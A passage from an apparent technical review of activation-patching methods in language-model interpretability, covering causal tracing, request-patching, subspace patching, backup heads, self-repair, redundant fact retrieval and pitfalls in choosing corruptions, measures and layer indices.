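Patching the source token stops working at layer 6, but the information doesn't all reach the last token until layer 14. In a sweep of only these two tokens, the two curves sum to 0.7 after layers 6 to 13, and the experimenter couldn't tell whether the missing 0.3 is at another token or results from an interaction.

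If all the information went through the middle token, patching a clean activation into either the source or the last token would restore none of the effect in the layers after the middle token has copied the information and before the last token reads it. The same happens when the model needs both readings, but patching corrupted activations into a clean run distinguishes the two cases. With a relay, corrupting either the source or the last token in those layers does no damage, because the middle token holds a clean copy that the last token hasn't read yet. When the model needs both readings, corrupting either token removes the whole effect.

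### The layer where the answer seems to arrive

Suppose two prompts contain the same story but ask different questions about it. If patching the last token's vector after a middle layer makes the model answer the other prompt's question, the patched vector may already have contained that answer. Or it may have contained only the question, and later heads looked up the answer in the story. The output would be the same in either case, because both prompts contain the story.

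Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, distinguished the two possibilities by also changing the story, an intervention they call request-patching. Suppose the question in the donor prompt is about the city in its story, while the recipient prompt has a different story, about Bob in Paris, and a question about the character's name. After the patch at the last token, the model outputs "Paris". "Paris" is neither the donor's answer nor the right answer to the recipient's question, so the vector must have carried the request for a city.

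The experiment covered 15 sets of retrieval tasks, including questions about stories, translation and computer code, and 18 open models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. In 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task, the answer to the donor's question about the recipient's text received more than 70% of the probability that the model normally gives to a correct answer. The recipient's own question remains in the prompt after the patch, so later layers could have read it again and returned to the original request, but in most cases they evidently did not do so strongly enough to undo the patch's effect.

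These models date from 2023 or earlier, and every task asks for a word that the model can identify from the prompt and a request. But newer models also build up an answer at the last token in stages. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" They patched the last token's stream from that question into "What day is five days after Thursday?" When they patched after layer 15, the model combined the donor's number with the recipient's day in 81% of such cases, here answering "Saturday", two days after Thursday. The patch brought over the donor's answer, here "Wednesday", only from about layer 18.

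A sweep that recorded only whether the answer changed would have located the transfer at layer 15, where the last token held the number but not yet the result. The experimenters could distinguish the two because their prompts give a different answer for each kind of information. Gandikota and colleagues used image prompts in a similar way to separate a request, a pointer and a finished answer.

Whole-vector patches could not isolate the day in the same way. By the time the day reaches the last token, the number is already there, so any patch that carries the day also carries the number. To separate them, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a matrix $R$ with a few orthonormal columns and swaps only the part of the stream that lies in their span:

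$$h = h_o + R\left(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o\right)$$

Here $h_o$ is the recipient's vector and $h_c$ is the donor's. With eight columns, swapping this part just before the MLP of layer 18 changed the day and left the number unchanged in 98.7% of the test pairs.

### Where information is stored

Meng and colleagues inferred from their traces that MLPs at the last subject token store facts. Restoring the MLP outputs there does show that these outputs help. But restoring the vector at "Needle" gives every later component the clean vector and everything it can work out from it. If the vector only identified the landmark, and a later component looked up the city, restoring it would bring "Seattle" back just as well. The later knockout study by Geva and colleagues points to such a division of labour, with attention at the last token selecting the attribute. (Whether the tokens and layers that tracing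 picks out are the best ones to edit is a separate question.)

The same curves appear when the model has no fact to retrieve. In the weekday questions, "Thursday" is a word in the prompt, yet patching it has an effect in early layers that fades later. GPT-2 XL might be recalling a fact about the Space Needle or repeating a sentence it memorised word for word. In both cases, the source patch has to lose its effect by the last layer, and the patch at the last token has to gain it. Rewording the prompt would be a better test, because it should do little harm to factual recall but disrupt the repetition of a memorised sentence.

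Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gives a detailed example of a difference that is found in one place but comes from another. He compared base models with their post-trained versions, which were trained further to become assistants. The donor and recipient models receive the same prompt but have different weights, so patching tests where in the network the effect of this training is located.

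One of his tasks was to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The base model of OLMo 2 was poor at this, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate example dialogues, largely repaired the fault. Laubrock copied vectors from the fine-tuned model into the base model and measured the share of the improvement that came with them:

| Patched tokens | After layer 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
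|---|---|---|---|---|
| The statement | 22% | 82% | 67% | 33% |
| The tokens after it | 36% | 37% | 52% | 97% |

The statement's share of the improvement rises and then falls. The two models are almost identical at the embedding, so the statement's vectors gain their advantage only as the fine-tuned layers process them. After layer 12, these vectors contain something that the base model's upper layers can use. From layer 20 on, patching the statement has no effect, and the last token alone accounts for 89% of the improvement.

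The shares total 119% after layer 12 and 130% after layer 16, whereas additive shares could not exceed 100%. Some of the information later layers use is probably available in both places, although the measure of how well the model's scores separate true from false statements isn't linear.

The reverse patches test the earlier formula. Copying the base model's statement vectors into the fine-tuned model after layers 12, 14 and 16 removed 62%, 49% and 6% of the improvement, respectively (calculated from Laubrock's scores). Subtracting the shares of the tokens after the statement from 100% gives 63%, 48% and 3%. The formula doesn't guarantee this match, because the upper layers now belong to different models. The close agreement suggests that both sets of upper layers make about the same use of these vectors.

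In Apertus, another model that fine-tuning repaired, the statement never transferred more than 23%, while the tokens after it transferred 46% after layer 6 and 96% after layer 10. By the middle of the network, the tokens after the statement carry the repair in both models, so the difference between the models is visible only in the earlier layers. Fine-tuning changed how OLMo 2 represents the statement, whereas in Apertus the improvement appears mainly at the tokens that follow.

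Even the full sweep doesn't show which computation caused the effect. Laubrock notes that patching the later tokens also transfers everything they received from the statement in lower layers. He suggests exchanging the statement's vectors in all layers up to a given depth at once, which would distinguish between what those tokens read and what they computed themselves, but he did not try it.

Two Gemma 3 models resemble the invented cases. In the 4-billion-parameter version, patching the post-trained model's statement vectors into the base model transferred at most 19% of the repair, but patching the base model's statement vectors into the post-trained model after layers 11 and 14 removed nearly all of it. The changed statement was necessary at those layers but far from sufficient, as when a model needs two readings. In the 12-billion-parameter version, patching the tokens before the statement,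 which contain the question, transferred 90% of the repair after layer 16 of 48, while patching the tokens after the statement transferred 9%. A sweep limited to the statement and later tokens would have missed most of the effect at that layer. Both results are less certain than those for OLMo 2 because the Gemma base models gave only about a fifth to a quarter of their probability to "True" and "False".

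### When a patch has no effect

Sweeps often test only a few layers to save computation, but a token can matter even if patching it at one of those layers has no effect. In another of Laubrock's tasks, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Fine-tuning made Apertus worse at this. Swapping the text's vectors between the original and fine-tuned versions after layer 16 made hardly any difference, while swapping those of the question and answer cue transferred the full decline.

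He warns that this zero does not make the text's vectors irrelevant, because by layer 16 the later tokens have already read the recipient's own version of the text, and the patch can't undo that. He repeated the exchange at 12 layers. Putting the fine-tuned model's text vectors into the base model after layers 2 to 12 transferred 22% to 46% of the decline. Putting the base model's text vectors into the fine-tuned model after layers 4 to 12 undid 30% to 64% of the decline. Neither exchange had any effect from layer 14 on. In OLMo 2, exchanging the text vectors had no effect at any of the 12 layers.

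The zero result for OLMo 2 is much stronger evidence because it covers the layers at which later tokens could still have read the text. But any patch tests only what differs between the two runs, so it would miss the reading that both versions of the model still need to do to judge the text.

Patching results at the last token can be similarly misleading. In Laya, restoring the markers too early failed because they read the corrupted names again. When an early patch at the destination gives a low value, the information may not have arrived yet, or it may have arrived but later reading overwrites it.

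### A head in layer 18

In the weekday task, patching the day at its own token works in early layers. Feucht and colleagues write that the effect is gone after layer 17, and they suggest that a head in layer 18 copies the day to the last token. This is a reasonable guess, but layer-by-layer patching can't identify a head because it replaces the whole residual stream, and layer 18 alone has 32 heads that could read from the day.

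The layer is not certain either. If heads in layers 16 and 18 both copied the day and one copy was enough, the source patch would keep working until layer 18, and the head in layer 16 would go unnoticed. According to the plot's caption, the effect ends at "layer 15-17". This is less precise than the text and might reflect several readings, or differences between prompts.

Their subspace experiments fit the guess. Swapping the input at the last token just before the MLP of layer 18 succeeded 93% of the time for months, 94% for hours and almost 99% for days. After that MLP, the rate for months fell by about 80 percentage points, as expected if the MLP had used the month to compute the answer. So the input had reached the last token by the time the attention of layer 18 had finished. The swap doesn't show whether one head or several brought it there, or how much came from earlier layers.

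Feucht and colleagues report no test of individual heads, so the copying head remains unconfirmed. One could patch the output of each head in layer 18 at the last token, or block each head there from attending to the day's token. Swapping the values at the day's token would then show whether the head copies the day itself. In Laya, tests of individual heads found the computation spread over many of them.

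The same study does have component-level evidence for the MLP of layer 18. The experimenters looked for neurons whose outputs lie largely in the subspace that holds the answer, and found 28, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero instead left accuracy at 86%.

### An answer or an instruction to find one

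Patching attention outputs instead of the whole stream narrows the search to what heads have written, but it does not show whether they wrote content or a signal. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) faced this question when studying Llama-3.1-8B in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. Their prompts contain a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", an instruction to follow or ignore it, and a question about the capital. They had fine-tuned the model to answer "London" or "Paris" according to the instruction.

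They then took two prompts that differ only in the instruction and patched the combined output of all heads in a layer, at the last token only. Doing this in layers 12 to 16 together was enough to switch the answer from "London" to "Paris" or back. The same switch would occur whether the heads in these layers wrote the answer itself or wrote which source to use, with later layers then fetching the answer from the statement or from what the model had learned.

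To decide between these explanations, Minder and colleagues used a method that uses the model itself to convert an intermediate vector into token probabilities. When they switched the answer to the one in the statement, that answer stayed improbable until after layer 24, well after the patched layers. This favours the signal explanation, though the method might miss an answer encoded in the vector in another form.

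A further experiment makes the case much stronger. The researchers learned a single direction in the residual stream after layer 16, removed the instruction from the prompt, and set the stream's value along this direction to 6 to make the model follow the statement or −6 to make it ignore the statement. The model gave the right answer under both settings for 83% of the questions, compared with 95% when the prompt contained the instruction. The same two values worked for questions about many different subjects, so they can't have encoded specific answers such as "London" or "Paris". On this task, then, the heads in layers 12 to 16 seem to act together as signal-writing heads, although the experiment doesn't show which of them write the signal.

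Their search changes only what heads write at the last token, so it would miss a head that first copied the instruction to the question, even if the heads in layers 12 to 16 depended on that copy. It also doesn't show which tokens the heads in those layers attend to. A head in layer 14 could write a decisive vector after reading either the instruction itself or a summary of it at another token.

The list of important layers may not be unique, since finding one set that can produce the switch doesn't rule out others. For some of the comparisons, Minder and colleagues reported slightly different layers, found by hand, in an earlier version of the study. They state in a footnote that those layers also reflected the model's true behaviour.

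### What sweeps are good for

A large effect in a sweep is more informative than a small one. If patching the source token after layer 10 restores the whole logit difference, the later layers can read all the necessary information from that token, whatever earlier layers have read. If patching the last token after layer 20 restores the whole difference, the vector there is enough for the remaining layers to produce the answer in the recipient's prompt. Both statements hold for every case in the invented example.

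Sweeps also take relatively few runs and don't require a theory about which components matter. Covering 32 layers and 15 tokens takes 480 patched runs, while patching each of 32 heads separately at the same places would take 15,360. Sweeping every token can turn up unexpected ones, such as the tokens before the statement in Gemma 3. Patching in both directions helps distinguish redundant readings from readings that the model needs together. If individual tokens have only small effects, researchers can patch them in groups.

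Feucht and colleagues used their sweep in this way, to choose a token for closer study. The sweep led them to the last token, where they then found the subspaces and the neurons. In their title for that part of the work, they call it coarse localization, which is a good description of what such a sweep can provide.

Some applications need only coarse, layer-level knowledge. Variengien and Winsor used request-patching against prompt injection, in which text hidden in the input diverts the model from its task. They took the last token's vector from one prompt whose output a person had checked and patched it into runs on prompts with distracting text. This raised Pythia-12b's accuracy on a question-answering task from 15.5% to 97.5% and changed nothing on prompts without distractions. Later layers could still read the distracting text, so most of its influence must have passed through the last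 token's stream before the patched layer. Because the patch replaced that stream as a whole, it worked without anyone knowing which heads had written the distraction into it.

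## How backup mechanisms and artificial inputs distort the results

An intervention can put a model in a state that no prompt would produce, and every later component then responds to that state. Their responses may hide what a head does in an ordinary run, or produce an effect the head doesn't normally have.

### Backup name movers

The name movers of GPT-2 Small (2019) have the largest positive direct effects in the circuit for names. But when Wang and colleagues knocked out all of them at once, the logit difference, which measures the model's preference for "Mary", fell by only 5%. They repeated path patching on the altered model and found other heads that now affected the logits directly. They called the eight strongest of these heads "backup name movers".

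In the unaltered model, four of these eight heads behave much like name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the first mention of the repeated name, and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses.

This compensation can make a readout head look unimportant. Suppose a head directly adds 2.0 to the logit difference, and later heads add an extra 1.8 when it is missing. Removing the head then lowers the logit difference by only 0.2. Ranking heads by the effect of removing them would place this head below one that adds 0.5 and has no backup, although the first head contributes four times as much in an ordinary run. In the earlier formula, the first head has a direct effect of 2.0 and an indirect effect of −1.8.

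Rushing and Nanda point out in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) that the backup heads also copy names on ordinary text. When given the residual stream that the name movers read, the backup heads began copying names on this task too. Earlier components may write a signal that a name needs copying, and the name movers may cancel that signal once they have copied one. Without the name movers, the signal would remain and the backup heads would respond to it. Copy suppression also explains part of the compensation, because a suppression head has less to suppress when earlier heads no longer predict the name.

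### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. On 1,209 factual prompts, they measured each attention layer's effect on the most likely next token in two ways. For the direct effect, they applied the unembedding to the layer's output. For the total effect, they replaced that output with the layer's output on each of 15 other prompts and averaged the results.

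The researchers expected the total effect of removing a layer to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removal takes away the layer's contribution and may also break later components. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller.

To find out why, they measured the direct effects of all later layers before and after removing an attention layer. In their examples, the attention heads of layer 20 contributed more after the removal, while the contributions of other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLPs, which often lower the leading token's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The size of the removed direct effect best predicted the compensation at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance.

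Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. But McGrath and colleagues found backup behavior in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favor networks that have replacements.

The two responses have different implications for the removed component. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with an output $y = x + f$, where $x$ is an early component's contribution, normally equal to $u$, and $f$ is the response of a later one:

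| | Ordinary run | After removing $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | $x = u,\; f = -u,\; y = 0$ | $x = 0,\; f = 0,\; y = 0$ |
| Backup | $x = u,\; f = 0,\; y = u$ | $x = 0,\; f = u,\; y = u$ |

Removing the early component leaves the output unchanged in both cases. With erasure, the component contributes nothing lasting to the output, but with a backup it supplies the entire output in the ordinary run. The experimenter can tell the cases apart by measuring the later components' direct effects with and without the early component. This takes little extra work because both runs are needed anyway.

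### Single heads and normalisation

Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda tested individual heads on ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct next token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ the change in the head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is gone and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is about 0.3. This is a net figure. A head whose output is useful to one later component (0.4) and compensated for by another (0.7) would also have a self-repair of 0.3.

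In tests on a million tokens of text for Pythia-1B and smaller samples for some other models, the models compensated for the removal of many heads, especially in later layers. This self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

In Pythia-1B, it occurred even for heads in the last layer, which have no attention heads or MLPs after them. The cause is the final normalisation. It divides the residual vector by a factor $S$ that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and all remaining contributions count for more. If nothing else changes,

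$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$ instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in the normalisation factor makes the head's contribution look 38% smaller. With the same direct effect, a logit difference of 3 changes by $0.06 - 0.51 = -0.45$, so the logit difference is less sensitive to this error.

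The result also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. $S/S'$ exceeded 1 on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, 99% when they used its average output, and 100% when they used zeros. For another head, setting the output to zero could raise the correct token's logit although the head's direct effect was positive.

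"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" estimates that normalisation makes up for about 30% of an ablated head's direct effect on average. The paper limits the figure for each token to between 0% and 100%, and describes the estimate as a rough indication. Elsewhere it describes the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

Much of the remaining self-repair comes from MLP neurons that normally erase part of what the head writes and have less to erase when the head is missing. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. In Pythia-160M, the neurons responsible varied between prompts. No neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens, so an experimenter can't just switch off a fixed set of neurons to prevent the repair.

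All these measurements are of direct effects. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that previous-token heads and induction heads don't undergo self-repair, but they did not test this systematically. If they are right, ranking heads by how much damage removing them does would underestimate the importance of readout heads more than that of signal-writing heads.

### Layers that correct each other in ordinary runs

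Some compensation may not need a backup. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, a layer tends to write partly in the opposite direction to the layer before it. The average cosine similarity is about −0.2 and can be as low as −0.4. Non-adjacent layers don't oppose each other on average, and the effect is absent from GPT-2 and the Phi models.

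One experiment varied a layer's contribution between zero and twice its normal size to test whether the next layer responds to it. The larger the contribution, the more strongly the next layer opposed it. When the contribution was removed entirely, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing contribution, most strongly in early layers.

A linear approximation shows how correction and compensation can be the same response. Let a layer write $a$ and the next layer write $b$. If the first layer's output is missing, the next layer writes approximately $b - Ja$, where the matrix $J$ describes its response to small changes. In a direction where the layer fully cancels any change, $Ja = -a$. The stream then gains

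$$a + b \;\text{ in the ordinary run}, \qquad b - Ja = b + a \;\text{ after the removal}$$

so the two runs are identical from that point on.

Patrawala and colleagues found some directions that the next layer cancels almost completely and others that it reinforces by about half. They suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes the inappropriate ones, but they did not test this. They also warn that removing a layer's whole contribution creates an artificial state, and that the resulting compensation might have another cause. Removing a layer is a much larger change than removing one head, so the approximation may hold better for a head, but they did not test individual heads.

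### Measuring a head despite compensation

Path patching to the final residual vector freezes the later heads, which avoids most of these problems but excludes any effect that passes through those heads. If the MLPs are not frozen too, the result still includes their compensation.

Freezing the normalisation factors at their values from the ordinary run removes that source of self-repair. This only requires saving them, but the frozen factors no longer match the length of the altered residual vector, which is another artificial state. Replacing a head's output with its output on another prompt disturbs the model less than setting it to zero, but single replacements give noisy results, so the experimenter needs many of them.

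Removing a head together with its suspected backups can reveal redundancy. If removing either of two heads does no harm but removing both does, each can compensate for the loss of the other. It is hard to know which heads to combine, because the 26 heads in the circuit for names alone have about 67 million subsets, and Wang and colleagues could test only a small sample of them.

Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is less of a problem if the aim is only to find important heads, because a few heads matter far more than the rest and usually still stand out after partial compensation. Their argument is reasonable for ordinary text, but on a narrow task the compensation can be nearly complete, as it was for the name movers.

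### Several routes to the same fact

A model may also have several sets of layers that can retrieve the same fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. For each model, they used 2,000 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the models complete with "German". They looked for a small set of layers through which the vectors at "Angela Merkel" must pass.

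They first used an operation called locking to find where this processing can stop. Locking takes the name's vectors after one layer and reuses them in all later layers, which can read the vectors but not develop them further. The earliest layer at which locking preserved the answer averaged 4.61 in Llama, which has 32 layers, and 7.97 in Qwen, which has 36. For some facts it was layer 15 or later.

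They then used a second operation, isolating, to find out which of the layers up to that point were necessary. It needs a comparison prompt with a different name and answer, such as "Bill Gates" and "English". To test layers 4 and 8, for instance, they changed the vectors at the name as follows:

1. Layer 4 receives the original embedding of "Angela Merkel".
2. Layer 8 receives the output of layer 4.
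3. The other layers up to layer 8 receive the vectors for "Bill Gates".

If the model still answers "German", it doesn't need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name. It also doesn't need later tokens to read her name in those layers, where they can read only vectors for Gates.

The search starts at the embedding and jumps to the deepest layer it can reach without changing the answer. It repeats this from each new layer until locking shows that no further processing is needed, and the result is the primary path. To find an alternative path, Hochman and colleagues ran the same search but let it continue to the end of the model.

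| | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Average number of skipped layers | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Average layer where the path ends | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |

Most paths contain several layers, so no single layer retrieves the fact. In Qwen, 78.6% of primary paths skip at least one layer, but in Llama only 33.1% do. The "non-contiguous" in the title therefore describes Qwen better than Llama.

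The search found an alternative path for 80.1% of prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. For about a third of prompts in each model, joining the start of one path to the end of the other also produced a working path. The search is greedy and tries only two upper limits, so it probably missed some paths.

It is less clear that the model uses these alternatives. The search always makes the longest possible jump, which favours deep layers. The layer where the alternative paths end also depends on what the skipped layers receive. When Hochman and colleagues gave those layers the last available vectors for Merkel instead of vectors for Gates, the average final layer moved from 13.93 to 17.73 in Llama and from 18.06 to 20.87 in Qwen, while path lengths changed little. They acknowledge that the model may never use the deeper routes in ordinary runs.

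#### Earlier readings still matter

The fact may not be fully available at the end of a path, because locking leaves all earlier layers untouched and later tokens may already have read information there. To test this, Hochman and colleagues gave the model the final vectors of the primary path in all later layers, but vectors for the other name in all earlier layers. Llama then failed to give the right answer in 44.5% of cases, and Qwen in 56.05%. In these cases the model also needed information from earlier layers, as in the invented example where two heads must both read the same token.

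They also tested what each layer on a path is needed for. They gave the layer the wrong name as input but restored its correct output, so later tokens could no longer read the right name in that layer. If the answer stayed correct, the layer only had to transform the name's vectors. In Llama, 50.1% of primary paths and 80.6% of alternative paths had at least one layer that also had to make information available to later tokens. About 15% of all paths in the two models required this as early as layer 0, where the model is unlikely to have retrieved the fact yet.

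### Where a fact is found and where an edit works

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the best places to edit a fact often differ from those that localisation methods such as patching identify. If patching showed where a model stores a fact, changing the weights there should be the best way to edit it. Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit works by changing a necessary step in processing the name, which need not be the step where the fact is stored.

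This is plausible, but they didn't edit any facts to test it. Redundancy could also lead to the opposite prediction. If two routes can each produce "German", changing one should leave the other intact, and the edit should fail. It can succeed only if the new information outweighs what the unchanged route provides.

An edit also doesn't have to change a necessary step, because it adds new information to the residual stream and can succeed wherever later heads still read the edited token. Suppose a model has finished retrieving a fact by layer 5, but attention heads at the last token keep reading from the subject until layer 15. An edit to the subject in layer 10 could then replace the old answer, even though no processing is necessary there. Patching finds vectors that can restore the original answer, but an edit can work anywhere that lets a new answer override the original.

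To test Hochman and colleagues' explanation, one could edit the same facts in layers on their paths and in skipped layers at similar depths. If the explanation is right, edits on the paths should succeed more often. This test would take far more work than a patching sweep, because each fact must be edited separately at each layer and each edit then checked on reworded prompts.

### Choosing a corruption and a measure

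Even without backups, the way a prompt is corrupted can change which layers and components appear to matter. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found this in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* when they compared adding random noise to the subject's embeddings with swapping in a similar subject. They recommend swapping the subject, because noise can produce internal vectors that the model never encounters on real text.

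Whether a head appears to matter can depend on what the original input is compared with. For example, the number-recognising head in GPT-2 Small mattered in a comparison with random noise but not in one with a different number.

Averages can similarly leave information in place. If Wang and colleagues had averaged over sentences in which a name repeats, the averages would still have encoded the repetition.

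The choice of measure can also change which components appear important. Suppose the model chooses between only two answers, and the logit difference between the right and wrong answers is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. The probability of the right answer is then 95.3% on the clean prompt and 4.7% on the corrupted one.

| Effect of the patch | Logit difference | Restoration by logit difference | Restoration by probability |
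|---|---|---|---|
| adds 1 | −2 | 17% | 8% |
| subtracts 1 | −4 | −17% | −3% |
| adds 5 | 2 | 83% | 92% |

Measuring probability almost hides a head that works against the right answer, because the corrupted prompt leaves little probability to remove. Restoring five layers that each add 1 gives 92% when they are patched together, but only 8% when each is patched alone. In their causal tracing of GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues measured probability and restored several neighbouring MLPs at once, so their peak may overstate how concentrated the effect is.

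Comparing measures takes little extra work because the same runs provide both the logits and the probabilities. Comparing corruptions requires another set of runs, and replacing the subject also requires a second prompt with the same number of tokens and a known answer. If the same layers stand out under both corruptions, the result is less likely to depend on how the prompt was corrupted.

### When a patch along one direction activates a dormant route

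Patching only part of a vector, as in distributed alignment search, can produce an effect that patching the whole vector does not. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

Consider a vector with two entries. The first is 1 for one answer and −1 for the other, but no later component reads it. The second is 0 on every prompt, but setting it to 1 would cause a later component to change the answer. With the recipient $h_o = (-1, 0)$ and the donor $h_c = (1, 0)$, patching the whole vector gives $(1, 0)$ and leaves the answer unchanged.

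Now suppose a search selects the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Patching only along this direction gives

$$h_o + v\,(v \cdot h_c - v \cdot h_o) = \begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The patch changes the answer because it turns a difference in the unread entry into a value of 1 in the dormant entry. The experimenter might conclude that the model uses $v$ to choose its answer, although the second entry never varies in ordinary runs.

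Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that reasonable explanations can also meet Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion, and that the cases Makelov's team found in practice result from how the team trained and evaluated its directions. The first objection has some force for MLPs. When an MLP with 3,072 neurons writes into a stream of 768 dimensions, at least 2,304 independent directions of neuron activity have no effect on its output. A direction that accurately describes what the neurons represent will often have a component in the space spanned by these directions, so such a component alone does not show that the patch used a dormant route.

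A better test also patches the whole vector, which takes one more run per pair of prompts. If only the partial patch changes the answer, a dormant route is a likely explanation, although parts of the whole vector could also cancel each other. The experimenter can also split the direction into the part that later weights read and the part they don't, then check whether the first part varies between ordinary prompts. This requires knowing which weights matter, and this is much harder for the residual stream than for one MLP because many later components read the stream.

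### A misaligned layer index

A coding error can look like a finding about the model. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) appended either a right or a wrong one-token answer to each question, then copied one layer's input from the run with the right answer into the run with the wrong one and measured how much of the right token's logit returned. In StableLM-2 1.6B, the average was about 1 or higher for every range of layers, and 1.38 on one type of question.

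Marín traced this to a mismatch between the list of saved vectors and the layers that received them. The code handled Llama-2 and Mistral correctly, but StableLM-2 stores its layers under a different name, and each of its layers received a vector from near the end of the network. Marín excluded the model and corrected the code, but had not yet rerun the experiment.

Excluding StableLM-2 is justified because its restoration values vary suspiciously, with standard deviations of about 0.8. If the runs differ only in the last token, replacing that token's whole vector before any layer makes the rest of the run identical to the donor run, so restoration should be exactly 1 at every layer and for every question. Marín's reason for the exclusion, that a valid patch at the first layer can't restore the answer and that restoration can't exceed 1, is therefore not quite right.

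The same reasoning casts doubt on the results for the other two models. Restoration averaged about 0 in Llama-2 13B and no more than about 0.3 in Mistral 7B. A complete patch should produce higher values, though Marín interprets the low ones as a failure to find one decisive layer. Some sample answers in the appendix are whole sentences, so the runs may have differed in several tokens while the patch replaced only some of them.

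Two quick tests would catch errors like this. Copying a run's vectors into the same run should change nothing at any layer, and replacing every token's vector with the donor run's should reproduce the donor's output exactly. A few prompts are enough, and each needs two extra runs per layer.
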